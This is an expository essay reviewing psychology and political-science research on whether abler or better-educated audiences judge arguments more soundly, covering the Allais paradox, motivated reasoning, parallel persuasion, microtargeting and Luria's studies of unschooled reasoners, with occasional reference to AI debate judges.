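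No speaker can consult all reasonable people, so each has to imagine what they would accept, and people from different times and cultures imagine different things. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca recognise that this tempts speakers to declare anyone who disagrees unreasonable and leave them out. Some speakers treat an elite, such as scientists or philosophers, as representing everyone, but to people who do not accept its authority, that elite is just another particular audience. Psychologists face the same problem when they let students decide which arguments are strong, and replacing the students with professors reduces it only if professors are better judges of the matter in question.

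Psychologists have tried to make this view testable. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, use what they call the understanding/acceptance principle, which says that the better people understand a correct rule of reasoning, the more likely they are to follow it. If that is true, a shift towards a rule as people understand more is evidence that the rule is correct. Researchers can check whether abler and more reflective people favour one answer, or explain the arguments for and against each answer and see who changes their answer.

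The principle goes back to Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), whose *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* tested a famous rule for choosing between gambles. The dispute began with a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In its best-known version, people first choose between gambles A and B, then between C and D. One of 100 tickets, drawn at random, decides the prize:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
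|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them a millionaire for certain, and then choose D over C because both are long shots and D pays more. The statistician Leonard Savage held that this combination is a mistake. Under his sure-thing principle, tickets 12 to 100 should not affect either choice, because they pay the same in A as in B and the same in C as in D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A should also prefer C. Allais replied that certainty has a value of its own, which a ticket-by-ticket comparison misses. When Allais had put a similar problem to Savage in 1952, Savage had made the same combination of choices himself, but he changed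 his mind on reflection.

Slovic and Tversky had 29 people make choices of this kind, showed them an argument for the position they had not taken, and let them choose again. Violating Savage's principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but economists at the University of Osnabrück later got a similar result with 147 people who could win real money. Sixty of them violated the principle before reading an argument, and 61 did afterwards.

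The total number of violations in the Osnabrück experiment stayed stable, but many people changed their choices. Of the 60 who had violated the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's case. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading his. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse (B and C, in the table above), for which nobody has offered a serious justification. Afterwards, 50 people chose Allais's pattern and only 11 chose the reverse. The arguments moved people away from the reverse pattern but did not settle the disagreement between Savage's principle and Allais's pattern.

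How researchers present the principle also seems to matter. In Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), 83% of people said they wanted their choices to obey the sure-thing principle, stated as a general rule. Three quarters of them then violated it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% of the violators changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule. This evidence supports Savage more than Slovic and Tversky's does, possibly because people endorse a general rule more readily than its consequences in a particular case.

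None of these experiments settles whether abler people side with Savage. Stanovich and West did compare students of different ability, but on eight other reasoning tasks. Students with higher SAT scores were more likely to give the answer textbooks count as correct, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.47. Stanovich and West take this as support for the textbook answers.

But one of their problems gave the opposite result. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a person chosen at random tests positive, how likely is it that they have the disease? Out of 1,000 people, the test flags the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so the probability is about one in 51, or 2%. Yet students who answered above 90% had higher ability scores than those who answered below 10%. When Stanovich and West explained the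 standard solution to participants, their answers did not move strongly towards it.

Taken literally, the principle would count this as evidence against 2%, but it seems more likely that the abler students were wrong. The general frequency of the disease is relevant here because the problem specifies that the person is chosen at random, though some critics argue that such frequencies tell us little about individual cases. Stanovich and West suspect that many of those who gave low answers had not reasoned their way to them either, and some may have just repeated the "one in 1,000" from the question. If so, neither group understood the problem very well, and the students' scores are weak evidence of what people would accept if they did understand it.

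Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, doubts that the principle can decide between rival rules and finds little evidence that anyone has applied it successfully. His subtitle, "I understand it, but don't accept it", describes many of Slovic and Tversky's participants well. If defenders of the principle could always reply that such people had not really understood, the principle could never be shown to be wrong. Researchers would need to test understanding separately before asking people whether they agree, for instance by having them apply the rule to a new case or state the argument in their own words.

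Even with such a test, abler people's acceptance of an answer is evidence for it only if they accept right answers more often than wrong ones on questions of that kind. Suppose they accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones after hearing the arguments. Their acceptance then doubles the odds that an answer is right, raising a 50% chance to 67%. If they accept 80% of both, their acceptance doesn't change the odds. If they accept 40% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, as might happen with problems like the disease test, their acceptance lowers a 50% chance to 33%.

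Those rates depend on more than ability. Both sides need competent advocates, or the audience may only be choosing the better speaker. The abler group may also share a reason for agreeing that is unrelated to the merits. Economics graduates may accept Savage's principle because their courses taught it, and university graduates may share political loyalties that affect how they hear an argument. Agreement among a thousand people with the same training can be little better evidence than the agreement of one. And when people disagree because they value different things, as they may about how much certainty matters, greater understanding may not lead them to agree.

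The only direct way to learn the two rates is to test the audience on questions with known answers. Researchers studying AI debate can do this by hiding the answer from the judge, but they then have to assume that the rates also hold for the questions debate is intended for.

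## The view that abler audiences defend what they already believe

Petty and Cacioppo accepted that a person's initial opinion can bias even careful thought. Other researchers think this bias is normal in politics and that ability makes it worse. Someone who meets an unwelcome argument can either change their mind or look for a flaw. Finding flaws takes knowledge and reasoning skill, so the people best able to follow an argument are also best able to find reasons to reject it. If they use that skill mainly on arguments they dislike, an even-handed debate could leave able people on opposite sides further apart than before.

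Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, and his co-authors offer a reason why intelligent people would think like this. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) points out that one citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate or on policy. But a citizen with the "wrong" opinion can lose the trust of friends, and even a job. Each person therefore benefits from believing what their group believes, and good reasoners can find better evidence for it. Kahan and his co-authors call this identity-protective cognition. They think it is rational for the individual but bad for society. They also think it is rare, since few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans do not split along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and on questions like that Kahan's team expects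 abler people to use their ability to get the answer right.

### Political knowledge and the rating of arguments

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments with 126 and 136 students. The students gave their opinions on gun control or affirmative action (preferential treatment for disadvantaged groups, for example in hiring), then rated the strength of four arguments for the policy and four against. The arguments came from political parties and campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association. The researchers repeatedly asked the students to set their feelings aside and measured their political knowledge with a 17-question quiz.

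Taber and Lodge measured how closely ratings followed opinions by putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculating the slope between them. The slope is 0 if supporters and opponents rated the arguments alike, and 1 if the gap between the strongest opponents' and strongest supporters' ratings spanned the whole scale.

| | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first experiment | −0.23 | 0.67 |
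| Gun control, first experiment | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Affirmative action, second experiment | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Gun control, second experiment | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The most knowledgeable students favoured their own side in all four cases. The least knowledgeable clearly did so in only one, but in that case they were as partial as the most knowledgeable. Each figure comes from 17 to 24 students. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for affirmative action, but for gun control it was absent in the first experiment and marginal in the second.

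The knowledgeable students also behaved as the theory predicts. They spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all the thoughts they listed about those arguments were criticisms. In a separate task, they could choose which arguments to read, and they chose 70–75% of them from their own side.

When Taber and Lodge asked for the students' opinions again after they had rated the affirmative action arguments, they estimated that opinions had become about 27% more extreme among the most knowledgeable third and about 20% more extreme among the least knowledgeable third. On gun control, only the most knowledgeable third became more extreme, and that result was statistically weak. These results are the experiment's most direct evidence that argument polarizes able people, but there was no comparison group because every student read arguments.

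The experiment also could not measure how well people tell strong arguments from weak ones, because Taber and Lodge chose arguments that test readers had rated about equally strong on average. Wood and colleagues did vary argument quality, and in their experiment knowledge mainly made students resist the weak message.

Taber and Lodge consider a charitable reading in which "skepticism" replaces "bias" throughout their article, since an opinion that reflects years of thought may deserve more trust than a paragraph from a lobby group. They more firmly reject the idea that ignorant people make fairer judges. They think students who knew little showed less bias because those students lacked the motivation and the means to defend an opinion.

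### What different prior beliefs would explain

In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) build on the charitable reading to object that experiments in this field often confound political identity with prior beliefs about the facts. Democrats and Republicans, for example, also differ in what they believe gun laws do. Even a person with no party loyalty would judge a new study partly by whether its result seemed plausible.

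Suppose a study reports that gun bans cut crime. Everyone agrees beforehand that there is a 50% chance that the study is sound, in which case its result is correct. Otherwise its result is as good as a coin toss. A reader who starts out 80% sure that bans cut crime can work out how far to trust the study as follows:

- The chance that it is sound and reports a cut is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.
- The chance that it is worthless and reports a cut by luck is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
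- Given that it did report a cut, the chance that it is sound is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25), or 61.5%.

A reader who starts at 20% gets 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25), or 28.6%. The same calculation for two readers with milder opinions completes the table:

| Belief that bans cut crime, before | Chance that the study is sound | Belief that bans cut crime, after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61.5% | 92% |
| 60% | 54.5% | 82% |
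| 40% | 44.4% | 67% |
| 20% | 28.6% | 43% |

All four readers apply the same rule, and none is defending anything. Yet the two with firm opinions disagree about the study's quality by 33 points, while the two with mild opinions disagree by only 10. If knowledgeable students tend to have firmer beliefs about the facts, they would rate arguments much as Taber and Lodge's students did, even if they were trying to be fair.

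This defence has limits. Every reader in the table moves towards the study's conclusion, and the gap between the first and the last shrinks from 60 points to 49. A second, equally good study with the opposite result would return them all to where they started. So different priors can explain why people rate the same evidence differently, but in this simple case they can't explain why people move further apart after reading a balanced set of arguments. They could if the readers also disagreed about the source, for instance if one thought the researchers usually reported the opposite of the truth. The calculation also takes the 80% and 20% priors as given, and party loyalty may have produced them.

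### Numeracy and the gun ban table

Kahan and his co-authors used a task that avoids part of this problem. They asked 1,111 American adults what a set of invented figures showed, which has a right answer whether or not gun bans work in reality. Some participants read this table:

| | Cities where crime increased | Cities where crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Banned carrying concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
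| Did not ban it | 107 | 21 |

More cities had a ban than did not, so the reader has to compare proportions. Crime increased in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (84%), so the ban appears to reduce crime. The number 223 stands out, and a reader who looked only at it might conclude that bans increase crime. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which makes the ban look harmful. Two control groups saw the same numbers labelled as counts of patients who had or had not used a new skin cream, and whose rash got better or worse.

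Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. The researchers also gave participants a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. In the skin cream versions, 75% of the top tenth on this test solved the problem, and political views made no meaningful difference. In the gun ban versions, only 57% of the top tenth solved it.

Kahan's team then estimated how much more often people answered correctly when the right answer suited their politics. For people who had scored three on the numeracy test the gap was 25 percentage points, and for people who had scored seven it was 45. The difference of 20 points has a margin of error of 16, so it could be quite small. The estimates of how much a score of seven rather than three improved the chance of a right answer show where it came from:

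| | Right answer suits their politics | Right answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 points | +11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | +21 points | +3 points |

Kahan and his co-authors' explanation is that people stop thinking when a quick look gives the answer they want. A liberal Democrat who sees the 223 and concludes that bans increase crime has a reason to check, and will find the mistake if numerate, while a conservative Republican has no such reason.

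Numeracy did not make any group in the table more likely to be wrong. The gap widened because numerate people were much better than less numerate people at reading figures that suited them, but little or no better at reading the rest (the gains of 11 and 3 points could both be due to chance). So the table doesn't show that clever people are better at fooling themselves, though the result is often taken to mean that. On these estimates, a numerate judge would still be at least as reliable as a less numerate one, even about guns.

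One result the researchers did not expect fits the argument about prior beliefs. People of average politics and numeracy did 26 points better when the correct answer was that bans increase crime. Kahan's team suggests that many participants, whatever their politics, expected a ban not to work.

### Attempts to repeat the numeracy result

Other teams have mostly failed to find that numeracy widens the gap. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent success, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. Kahan had objected that failed replications often used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit. Stagnaro and his co-authors therefore used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, more than twice as many people as in the original study. One of the original researchers had agreed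 beforehand that the panel was good enough. They reused the figures from Kahan's study and randomly assigned each person one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

People showed partisan bias: they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped by almost the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). Kahan's theory predicts a difference between these coefficients, and the difference was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.94). On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was the opposite of the predicted one, with a bias of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest, though this contrast was not quite significant. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that was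 not significant either.

Other studies have found similar results. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 people figures about immigration. They found partisan bias, but highly numerate people showed no more of it than others did. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) found no sign of partisan bias when 1,114 Americans read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

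Prior beliefs seem to explain some of the disagreement between studies. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, repeated the gun and skin cream problems with 1,000 people recruited online. Numeracy increased the bias when they sorted people by what they had said about gun control before seeing the data, but not when they sorted them by political identity. Stagnaro's team, however, found that prior beliefs improved accuracy by about 6 points when the answer matched them, at any level of numeracy. Political identity still made a difference of about 8 points after they accounted for prior beliefs, so the Bayesian objection explains only part of the bias in that experiment.

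The difficulty of the task matters too. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, showed people in Britain a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. Instructions on how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it a lot. Many participants apparently relied on their opinions because the calculation was tedious, and accepted the unwelcome answer when the percentages were provided. In an AI debate, the opposing debater could do such calculations for the judge.

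### Education and the gap between parties

Surveys are the other main source of support for this view. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff reported that Americans with more education and more science knowledge hold more polarised beliefs on some controversial scientific topics. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* describes the pattern as a funnel, in which the gap between liberals and conservatives on issues such as climate change and stem cell research widens as education increases.

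Liberals and conservatives can be further apart among educated people even when both groups are more often right. Suppose that among people with little schooling, 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives accept some well-established finding, and that among graduates the figures are 90% and 55%. The gap is 35 points among graduates rather than 10, but graduates in both groups are closer to the truth. Research on climate change fits this general pattern. According to *Understanding factual belief polarization*, highly educated people are less likely to reject the scientific consensus, but political ideology predicts their views more strongly than it predicts the views of less educated people. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2022) reports that basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of people's beliefs across a wide range of scientific issues.

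The surveys can't show why the gap widens, either. Graduates may be better at defending their party's position, as Kahan would expect. But they may instead have a clearer idea of what that position is, or read different newspapers and have more friends who vote the same way. In those cases the gap could grow without anyone hearing an argument and rejecting it.

Education and intelligence may even have opposite effects. In *Education, Intelligence, and Attitude Extremity*, Makowsky and Miller measured how far Americans' survey answers on economic, social and environmental policy lay from the neutral position. More intelligent people gave less extreme answers, whether they were near the middle or far from it. Finishing high school also went with more moderate answers, but college was associated with stronger opinions among the people closest to neutral, and postgraduate study with even more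 extreme opinions among those already furthest from it.

One possible reason is that intelligence helps people see the merits of both sides, while a long education also gives them political commitments and like-minded company. The survey data cannot confirm this, but a researcher who records only schooling will mix the two associations together. Extremity also differs from polarisation, because two parties can drift apart while each stays fairly moderate. Neither is the same as error, since the extreme answer to some questions is the right one.

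### True and false headlines

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested the theory by asking people to judge real and fake news headlines, some of which favoured Democrats and some Republicans. The review *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* reports that people inclined to analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false ones suited their politics. PsyPost reported that the analysis controlled for age, gender and education. Pennycook said that those who fell for fake news were "just being lazy cognitively". If able people used their reasoning to protect their side, the most reflective should have been especially willing to believe fake headlines that favoured it.

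The same review describes one study of 1,973 participants that corroborated the result and another that reached the opposite conclusion. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* cites two reanalyses of the original data in which critics argue that Pennycook and Rand underestimated the influence of partisanship.

The critics could be right about partisanship without overturning the main finding that reflection makes people better judges. Suppose reflective readers believe 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones when the headlines suit their party, and 55% and 15% when they don't. Less reflective readers believe 70% of true headlines and 50% of false ones when the headlines suit their party, and 55% and 35% when they don't. Both groups favour their own side by 15 points, but the gap between belief in true and false headlines is 40 points for reflective readers and only 20 for the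 others.

Headlines are a limited test because they contain no supporting argument. A reader can reject a false one just because it sounds unlikely, without facing a persuasive argument for it. Reflective people may also simply know more about the news.

The best-supported part of this view is that people tend to interpret evidence as favouring their own side, and that ability does not reliably protect them from doing so. This is a reason to keep even very able judges away from questions in which they have a political stake. The stronger claim, that argument pushes able people away from the conclusion argued for, has much less evidence behind it. Surveys compare people who differ in ability, but they don't show how any argument affected them. Kahan's experiment tested how people read a table, not whether the table changed their opinion of gun bans. A direct test would check whether a sound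 argument moves able people who disagree with its conclusion further away from it. Experiments on whether contrary evidence backfires come close to this, and their results are part of the case for the fourth view.

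## The view that the same arguments move most audiences by similar amounts

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that groups start from different opinions, but the same argument moves them in the same direction and by about the same amount. He applies this to better and less well educated people as well as to political parties. He also argues that unwelcome evidence hardly ever backfires, pushing people away from the conclusion it supports. Many researchers had concluded that it can, based on a 1979 study by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime and reported that the two sides ended up further apart.

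Coppock distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the claim. The strong form is that an argument has exactly the same effect on everyone. He thinks this is false, since a large enough experiment will find some difference between almost any two groups. The weak form is that an argument does not move one group towards its conclusion and another away from it. He takes a position between the two, that groups differ in how far an argument moves them, but seldom by enough to matter in politics. He limits the claim to facts and arguments, and excludes "group cues", such as the news that Republicans in Congress support a bill, which usually makes Republican voters like the bill more and Democratic voters like it less.

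In his dissertation, Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, explains this pattern by proposing that people take a weighted average of their old opinion and the new information. Put as a formula:

change in opinion = weight given to the argument × (position the argument supports − starting opinion)

Suppose an argument supports a position of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. An audience that starts at 40 and gives the argument a weight of 0.1 moves 4 points, while one that starts at 60 and gives it the same weight moves 2. The two audiences move equally far only if the second gives the argument twice the weight. So the theory predicts parallel movement only under certain assumptions about how firmly each group holds its opinions. If well-informed people hold firmer opinions, they should move less than less-informed people who start from the same position.

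### Comparing groups in an experiment

To test the claim, researchers estimate an argument's persuasive effect separately in each group. Coppock's main illustration is a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued for taxing all incomes at 14.5%. The participants were 860 online workers and 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. They rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. The article had these effects, in points on that scale:

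| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

All four groups moved towards Paul's position, as the weak form of the claim predicts, but it is more debatable whether they moved by similar amounts. Among the online workers, the effect on Republicans was twice the effect on Democrats, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, given the standard errors (0.20 and 0.15). The two parties had started a little over a point apart, so the article widened the gap between them by roughly half, even though it persuaded both. This may be partly because the article named Paul as a Republican, which is a group cue.

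The professionals moved about half as far as the online workers from the same party. Ten days later, less than half of the professionals' change remained, compared with 58% to 80% of the online workers'. The experiment also tested four other articles, and *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) describes the public as only "marginally" more persuadable than the professionals across all five. The comparison is relevant to education because nearly all the professionals were presumably graduates, but they also differed from the public in knowledge, job and interest in politics.

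Coppock's dissertation tests education more directly, by comparing the effects of messages in 20 survey experiments across groups that differed in party, education or gender. If graduates and non-graduates respond alike, each message should have a similar effect on both groups. If only graduates take arguments in, the effects on non-graduates should all be near zero. If arguments backfire in one group, the two groups should move in opposite directions. Coppock found that the effects were highly correlated between groups, and he found no group that moved away from the information it received.

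A high correlation doesn't rule out differences in size, since it could be perfect even if every message moved one group twice as far as the other. These experiments also showed everybody the message. Outside a survey, people with little interest in politics may never see it, which is one reason Zaller expected awareness to matter. A debate judge also has to read the arguments, so in this respect the experiments are more like AI debate than an election campaign.

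Opinion polls give looser support. Coppock lists 31 studies of how opinion in different groups changes over time, and 30 found that the groups moved together. Several of the 31 compare levels of education. But the standard for "together" is generous. One example in Coppock's 2019 draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* is support for same-sex marriage, which rose by about 2.1 percentage points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. How similar the changes look also depends on the scale. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, approval of President Bush rose from 88% to 98% among Republicans and from 30% to 81% among Democrats. Those are rises of 10 and 51 points, but the odds of approving rose by much closer factors, about sevenfold among Republicans and tenfold among Democrats.

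### Evidence that people do not want to hear

Lord, Ross and Lepper had shown all their participants evidence on both sides and asked them how their opinions had changed. Without a comparison group, they could not tell what effect the evidence had. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, fixed this by randomly varying which evidence people saw in three large experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. None showed any backlash, even in conditions where theory made it most likely. Their online appendix reports tests for differences by party, ideology, and how extreme or important people's opinions were, but not by education.

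Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that some corrections of false political claims strengthened conservatives' belief in them. Later research, some of it by Nyhan, suggests that such cases are rare. The largest set of tests that Coppock cites is in Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood's *False Alarm* (2020), which covers more than fifty corrections of misinformation, none of which backfired.

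Coppock thinks backfire seemed so plausible because researchers confused disliking an argument with being unmoved by it. He imagines a progressive whose uncle demands a wall on the Mexican border throughout Thanksgiving dinner. Her liking for him drops from 90 to 8 out of 100, but her support for other spending on border security rises from 20 to 25. This distinction would reconcile the experiments with Taber and Lodge's, since students who gave an unwelcome argument a low rating may still have moved towards its conclusion.

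These experiments measure group averages, so they can't exclude backfire in individuals. An average gain of 5 points could come from nine people in ten moving about 6.7 points towards the conclusion and the tenth moving 10 points away. The experiments are still strong evidence against the prediction that unwelcome arguments generally drive able people further from the truth, at least if able people are among the groups that the researchers compared. The evidence is good for groups defined by party and prior opinion, but much thinner for groups defined by reasoning ability.

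### Fifty-nine tests of campaign advertising

Another problem with this research is that most experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why their results differ. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck avoided this in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* by repeating one design throughout the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned members of a representative sample of Americans to watch either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote. The team tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

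On average, an advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.05 points in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Attacks worked about as well as positive advertisements, and neither party's supporters clearly responded more than the other's.

These results are better described as small for everyone than as the same for everyone. The team estimated that the true effect on ratings varied across combinations of advertisement, party and type of state with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, about three times the average effect. A formal test rejected the hypothesis that all these effects were equal (p = 0.0002). The same test did not reject equality for voting intentions, and *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the p-value for that result from 0.96 to 0.096. If the effects on ratings follow a bell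 curve, over a third of the combinations moved people in the opposite direction to the one intended, but nearly all the effects were within about a third of a point of zero. That supports the team's conclusion that no audience had a large response.

Party was the only viewer trait they tested in this way. They recorded education but used it only to make their estimates more precise. They did not measure need for cognition, because they had chosen to pay for many short surveys instead of a few long ones.

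### Choosing a message to suit the audience

If audiences respond alike, a persuader gains little by giving each of them a different message. Even if they respond differently, tailoring helps only when the best message differs between them. Suppose statistics move graduates 9 points and non-graduates 5, while a personal story moves them 6 and 4. Statistics are then the better choice for both groups. But if statistics moved graduates 6 points and non-graduates 4, and the story moved them 4 and 6, giving each group its better message would raise the average effect from 5 points to 6, a gain of 20%, assuming the groups are the same size.

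Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured the gain from targeting in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They tested political advertisements on one sample, used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom, and tested the predictions on new people. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeting beat the alternative strategies by an average of 70% or more. However, the persuasive effects were small, and the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies. Matching messages to more than one trait produced no detectable further gain. An AI system that writes a new argument for each person might do better, since this study could only choose among existing advertisements.

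General advice about what kind of message to use has a poor record. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies that compared two versions of a message, covering 30 kinds of variation. The typical average difference was a correlation of 0.10, or about 55% of an audience persuaded instead of 45%. They also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the true effect in 95% of similar future studies would fall. Some of their results bear on questions that earlier theories raised:

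| Comparison | Average correlation | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided rather than one-sided | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Statistics rather than a story | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Adapted to the audience's culture or not | 0.07 | −0.22 to 0.36 |
| Strong rather than weak arguments | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More rather than less evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

For 28 of the 30 variations, the range included both positive and negative values, so the version that usually works better will sometimes work worse. Even strong arguments are not guaranteed to persuade better than weak ones. These reversals nearly always remain possible when researchers specify the audience or the topic. O'Keefe and Hoeken checked 93 cases with one such condition, and the range still included both positive and negative values in 90 of them. With two conditions, it did so in 211 of 214 cases.

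This makes it harder to predict which arguments suit less educated people, but it does not show that audiences are alike. Researchers have not yet identified what causes the reversals, and some of the causes may be traits of the audience. The review could test only conditions that the original studies had reported, and half of the 30 variations had too few studies to test any.

### The number of people a comparison needs

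Most studies have been far too small to show whether education makes a difference. Suppose people rate their belief from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25, and an argument moves them 5 points on average. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. With N people, half of whom read the argument, the standard error is 50/√N, so detecting the 5-point effect requires (2.8 × 50 / 5)² = 784 people. O'Keefe and Hoeken give almost the same figure, 780, for an effect of this size, but the median study in their review had 161 people.

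The standard error of a difference between two equally large groups is 100/√N, and the difference is usually smaller than the average effect. If the average effect is still 5 points, the requirements are:

| Effect on one group | Effect on the other | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 3,136 |
| 6.25 | 3.75 | 12,544 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 78,400 |

With 161 people, the two effects would have to differ by about 22 points for a study to detect the difference. Small studies that report such differences are therefore likely to have exaggerated them or found them by chance, especially because journals prefer to publish differences. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck note that if only their statistically significant results had been published, readers would have seen a few large effects and invented theories to explain them.

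The same arithmetic weakens the case for similarity. In the advertising experiments, the effect on Democrats was 0.035 points larger than the effect on Republicans, with a standard error of 0.035. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.10, so even with 34,000 people the true difference could be as much as twice the average effect.

Larger samples would still leave out people who never take part. Someone who struggles to read is unlikely to join an online panel, and 42% of the people who began the advertising surveys did not finish them. Weighting can adjust for recorded traits such as age or education, but if hardly any people with very low literacy took part, it cannot show how that group would have responded. The "less educated" group in these experiments consists mostly of people who can comfortably read a questionnaire, so the results provide little evidence about people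 without schooling.

### Equal movement and unequal discrimination

If every argument, sound or unsound, moved everyone equally, education would make no difference to how well judges discriminate. The evidence supports only rough similarity, which doesn't rule out a difference in discrimination. In the invented example from the start, the sound argument moved graduates 12 points and non-graduates 10, while the unsound one moved graduates 4 points and non-graduates 9. If we add two arguments for the opposite conclusion, with the same effects in the other direction, the effects on the two groups have a correlation of 0.92. A researcher could fairly report that graduates and non-graduates are persuaded in parallel, although graduates have a discrimination of 8 points and non-graduates of 1. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler would also have found parallel persuasion if they had used only their strong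 message about the environment.

Most of the experiments behind Coppock's claim did not vary how sound the arguments were. He describes Paul's article as lacking strong evidence, and it moved the policy professionals less than the public. That might be because the professionals noticed the weakness, or because they held firmer opinions about tax and would have resisted a good argument just as much. Testing a second article with better evidence for the same policy could have distinguished between these explanations. Coppock warns that false information persuades people just as other information does, and that corrections persuade them too, but this does not establish how much more a given audience is persuaded by true information than by false information.

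Testing discrimination directly can also require far fewer people. With the invented figures, an experiment would need about 35,000 people to detect the 1.5-point difference between the two groups' average effects. If the researcher instead gave half of each group the sound argument and half the unsound one, 1,600 people would be enough to detect the 7-point difference in discrimination.

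## Whether sound arguments persuade people with little schooling

Online surveys provide little information about people who can barely read. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who travelled to meet adults with no schooling and asked them to draw conclusions from a few statements.

In *The Making of Mind*, Alexander Luria describes an expedition he led in the early 1930s to villages and nomad camps in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, in Soviet Central Asia. Many adults there were illiterate, but the state was opening schools and merging private farms into collectives, so Luria could compare people who had taken part in these changes with people who had not. His team held long conversations with villagers in tea houses and around campfires, and gradually introduced some problems as riddles.

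One riddle went: all bears in the snowy far north are white, and Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, so what colour are the bears there? Illiterate villagers usually refused to answer. Some said they had never been to the north, or that there are different kinds of bears. A 37-year-old man insisted that "we don't talk about what we haven't seen", though he would have believed an old man who had seen a white bear himself. A young Uzbek who was listening then said that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears must be white. Hearing the correct conclusion and its basis did not persuade the older man. When asked which of them was right, he replied, "What I know, I say, and nothing beyond that!"

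His caution was reasonable. The bears on Novaya Zemlya really are white, but he had only a stranger's word for what bears in the far north look like, and a listener who can't check an argument's premises can't tell whether it is sound. He could still have said what would follow if the premises were true, which was all the interviewer wanted. Some villagers did this when the topic was cotton, which they knew better. When they were told that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry, and that England is cold and damp, they first objected that they had never been there. After a long discussion they reluctantly agreed that, "from your words", cotton could not grow in England. Luria adds that villagers reasoned perfectly logically about matters they knew at first hand.

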